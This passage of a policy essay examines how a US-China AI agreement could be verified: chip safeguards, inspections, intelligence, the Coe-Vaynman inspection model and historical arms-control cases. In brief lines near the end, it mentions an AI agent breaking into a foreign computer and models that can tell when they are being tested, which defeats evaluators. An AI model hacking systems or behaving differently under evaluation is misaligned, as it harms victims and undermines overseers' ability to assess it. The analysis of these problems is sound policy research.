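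National intelligence is the only method here that doesn't depend on the host's cooperation. Satellites can show new buildings and power lines, and spies or intercepted messages may reveal what happens inside. Harack and colleagues think these methods can show the broad shape of another country's AI effort, including its investment in chips and electricity, but can't reliably show what the country computes. Still, nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. American and Soviet negotiators valued such intelligence enough to bar each side from interfering with the other's monitoring.

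| Method | Readiness | Works without the host government's help? | Effect on openness and command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Probably years away | No | Would replace openness at declared sites, but needs command to bring secure chips into use |
| Taps and sensors | Probably years away | No | Would replace openness at declared sites, but needs command to get them installed |
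| On-site inspections | Available now | No | Replace some openness, but need command to open company sites |
| Staff interviews | Available now | No | Need some openness, because staff must dare to answer |
| National intelligence | Available now | Yes | Partly replaces openness, but works better in an open country |

Four of the five methods work only if the government can make its companies cooperate. As with a whistleblower programme, Beijing could probably get that cooperation faster than Washington, if its leaders wanted to.

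None of the five methods stops a training run, but a related technology could. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes chips that would not run a forbidden job and would resist tampering. These would replace command as well as openness, because neither a disobedient company nor a cheating ministry could use them to break the agreement. But they face major technical obstacles, and a government would worry that a rival might use the chips to shut down its AI industry. One proposed safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

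### Who broke the pledge

If inspectors find an oversized run, they still need to know whether the government was involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests judging by who reports it first. A host government can normally discover a company's violation sooner than a foreign inspector, so a government that reports first is probably honest, and one that says nothing may be complicit.

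This test is sensible, but a rival using it would sometimes blame the wrong party. The test depends on governments knowing what their companies are doing, and air monitoring revealed the illegal CFC-11 in China when nothing suggested that the central government knew about it. A rival that overestimates Beijing's knowledge could mistake a company's violation for one the state had ordered.

### Declared sites and hidden ones

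Past cases suggested that the illustrative open state had about a 22 per cent chance of exposing its own government's violation within a year, and the illustrative commanding state about 7 per cent. To see how much inspection could change, suppose that inspectors catch 70 per cent of the violations a rival would otherwise miss and that the other numbers stay the same.

| Chance within a year | Open state | Commanding state |
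|---|---|---|
| Undetected violation, no inspectors | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Undetected violation, inspectors reach every site | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Undetected violation, inspectors reach only declared sites and a cheating government uses a hidden one | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Any violation, detected or not | 26.2% | 12.7% |

If inspectors can reach every site, the type of government hardly affects the chance of an undetected violation. If they see only declared data centres, they deal with most cheating by companies but miss any secret centre the government has built. The government's own cheating then accounts for 84 per cent of the remaining doubt about the open state and 94 per cent of the doubt about the commanding one. Such inspections would make command less important, but the rival would still need leaks or spies to find the hidden site.

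The bottom row stays the same because the calculation does not include any deterrent effect from inspections. In practice, inspections would probably discourage some violations, especially by companies with no way to hide a large data centre. But command would still matter to a rival that cannot tolerate a single breach.

### When inspection gives away too much

Governments could in principle settle most of these doubts by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but they rarely agree to this. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why, using a model of two rivals. Inspectors who can see enough to confirm that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. If the inspecting state would gain more from using that knowledge than from keeping the agreement, the other state will not let the inspectors in.

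The model gives the minimum amount of inspection that an agreement needs. If we ignore the lower value of future gains, a state tempted to arm in secret will keep its promise when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the state can lose if the agreement ends, G is its gain from success compared with getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side includes λ because, in the model, a new weapon becomes known at once, which also ends the agreement.

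Suppose S is 10, G is 25 and k is 1. If the secret effort has a 30 per cent chance of success, the rival needs at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 40 per cent, the rival needs an 83 per cent chance. Suppose also that any chance of detection above 70 per cent would require inspections that expose too many military secrets. An agreement is then possible when the chance of success is 30 per cent, but not when it is 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but rapid progress in AI would also make a real agreement harder to reach. A country could also keep a successful model secret, which would make cheating more tempting than it is in the formula.

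The model implies that the two sides could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying. This is the main attraction of technology that can check an AI model without revealing it.

A closed state that refuses inspectors may be hiding a violation, but it may also be protecting its rulers. Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam's life, and inspectors wanted to search the presidential palaces where he lived. He had reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded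 in 2003.

Better-designed inspections can sometimes solve the problem of exposing military secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere inspections" for what became the INF treaty, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. American negotiators later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power. Those changes cleared the way for the treaty.

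### What each side gives up

Inspection exposes more in a closed state than in an open one. Coe and Vaynman compare two countries. In the open one, newspapers report on military and economic affairs, and civilian firms own the relevant sites. In the closed one, the government controls the press and the army owns the sites. Inspectors in the open country learn little that their government could not have read already, while those in the closed country may discover shortages, corruption or quarrels among officials. The closed state therefore gains less from inspecting its rival and reveals more when the rival inspects it. During the Cold War, the United States usually wanted inspections and the Soviet Union usually resisted them.

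Beijing can fairly reply that American openness does not extend to what Beijing needs to know. The American press does not publish laboratories' model weights or training methods, and a secret government programme could last for years. In the illustration, giving inspectors access to every site would raise a rival's chance of detecting a violation from 7 to 72 per cent for the commanding government and from 22 to 77 per cent for the open one. These gains, of 65 and 55 points, are much closer to each other than the usual argument implies.

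Beijing's position has some historical support. Between the world wars, Britain had a free press and an elected parliament but opposed inspection of its armed forces. Its Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far stocks of war material had fallen, and its minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France, and feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw how low the stocks were.

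China could add that inspectors may be spies, as some were in Iraq. Washington has a similar worry, because American companies make the best models and a Chinese inspector could learn how they do it. Inspection might therefore expose more commercial secrets in the open state and more political secrets in the closed one. Both losses would be smaller if inspectors visited only company data centres, far from military bases and security offices.

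In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Chinese scholar Dong suggests another way to reduce the loss. Dong argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Such proofs could answer much of a closed state's objection to inspection. But they would cover only declared models, so they can't replace the search for hidden sites.

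### Who inspected whom

Past treaties suggest that rivals usually do the checking themselves. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses a database at Uppsala University to study 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements among several countries, they did so in only 53 per cent of cases and left the rest to a body created by the treaty or to an outside organisation.

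An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would probably start with American inspectors in China and Chinese inspectors in the United States, the arrangement most likely to raise fears of spying. States have been more willing to use institutions when one party suspects another of cheating. Institutions were responsible for nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. An independent inspectorate could tell each government whether the other was complying without revealing anything else, but both would have to believe that it was impartial and free of spies.

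These figures count what treaties allow rather than what inspectors have done. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever used this power.

The same database gives some reason to doubt that the asymmetry between open and closed states rules out strong inspection. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how deeply inspectors can look and whether a government can delay them. The three highest scores, from 54 to 59, went to nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The researchers chose the weights behind these scores, but the gap is large. They attribute the strongest systems to political symmetry,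 because the two sides had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks from each other. They also warn that deep access would be much harder to obtain for AI.

### Which pledges would still need openness or command

A limit on the size of data centres would depend least on openness or command, because inspectors can count chips and satellites may spot a large site before anyone declares it. *How to Catch a GPU* distinguishes between limiting how fast a group of chips can compute and limiting how many operations a training run may use. Inspectors can largely check a limit on speed by counting chips. To check a limit on total operations, they must also know what the chips ran and for how long, which requires monitoring devices that are not ready yet. A rival would still need openness or good intelligence to find a hidden site, and would rely on the other government's command to stop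 a company that had spread its chips among many small sites.

A promise to test models before release needs more of both openness and command, at least for now. Someone must have the power to make companies submit their models, and outsiders must be able to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that reports from developers do not replace outside checks. Confidential Computing or a jointly guarded data centre could eventually provide those checks, but verifying that a test took place does not make it a good test. Scher notes that evaluators still lack methods that work reliably on models that can tell when they are being tested.

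Incident reports would still depend heavily on openness and command. An inspector can visit a data centre every month and never learn that an AI agent running there broke into a foreign computer between visits. The government needs command to get the company to report the incident, and openness to pass the report on to the rival. If it stays silent, as it could under the alert system Lim and Kok described, the rival again has to rely on leaks, victims or spies. Harack and colleagues thought governments could not yet verify an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies, and said only that "maybe" they could five years later.

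Bans on research would be the hardest to check, because the work needs little equipment. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Testing the methods at full scale takes many more chips, so inspectors who reviewed large training runs might notice an unpublished method, but they could not review a run in a secret data centre.

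Command would largely restrain known laboratories, which would probably obey a law backed by prison sentences. Scher speculates that a credible ban would cut frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of detecting covert projects. A government could therefore break such a ban in secret with a few servers and a small, loyal staff, and its rival would depend almost entirely on a whistleblower or a spy to find out.
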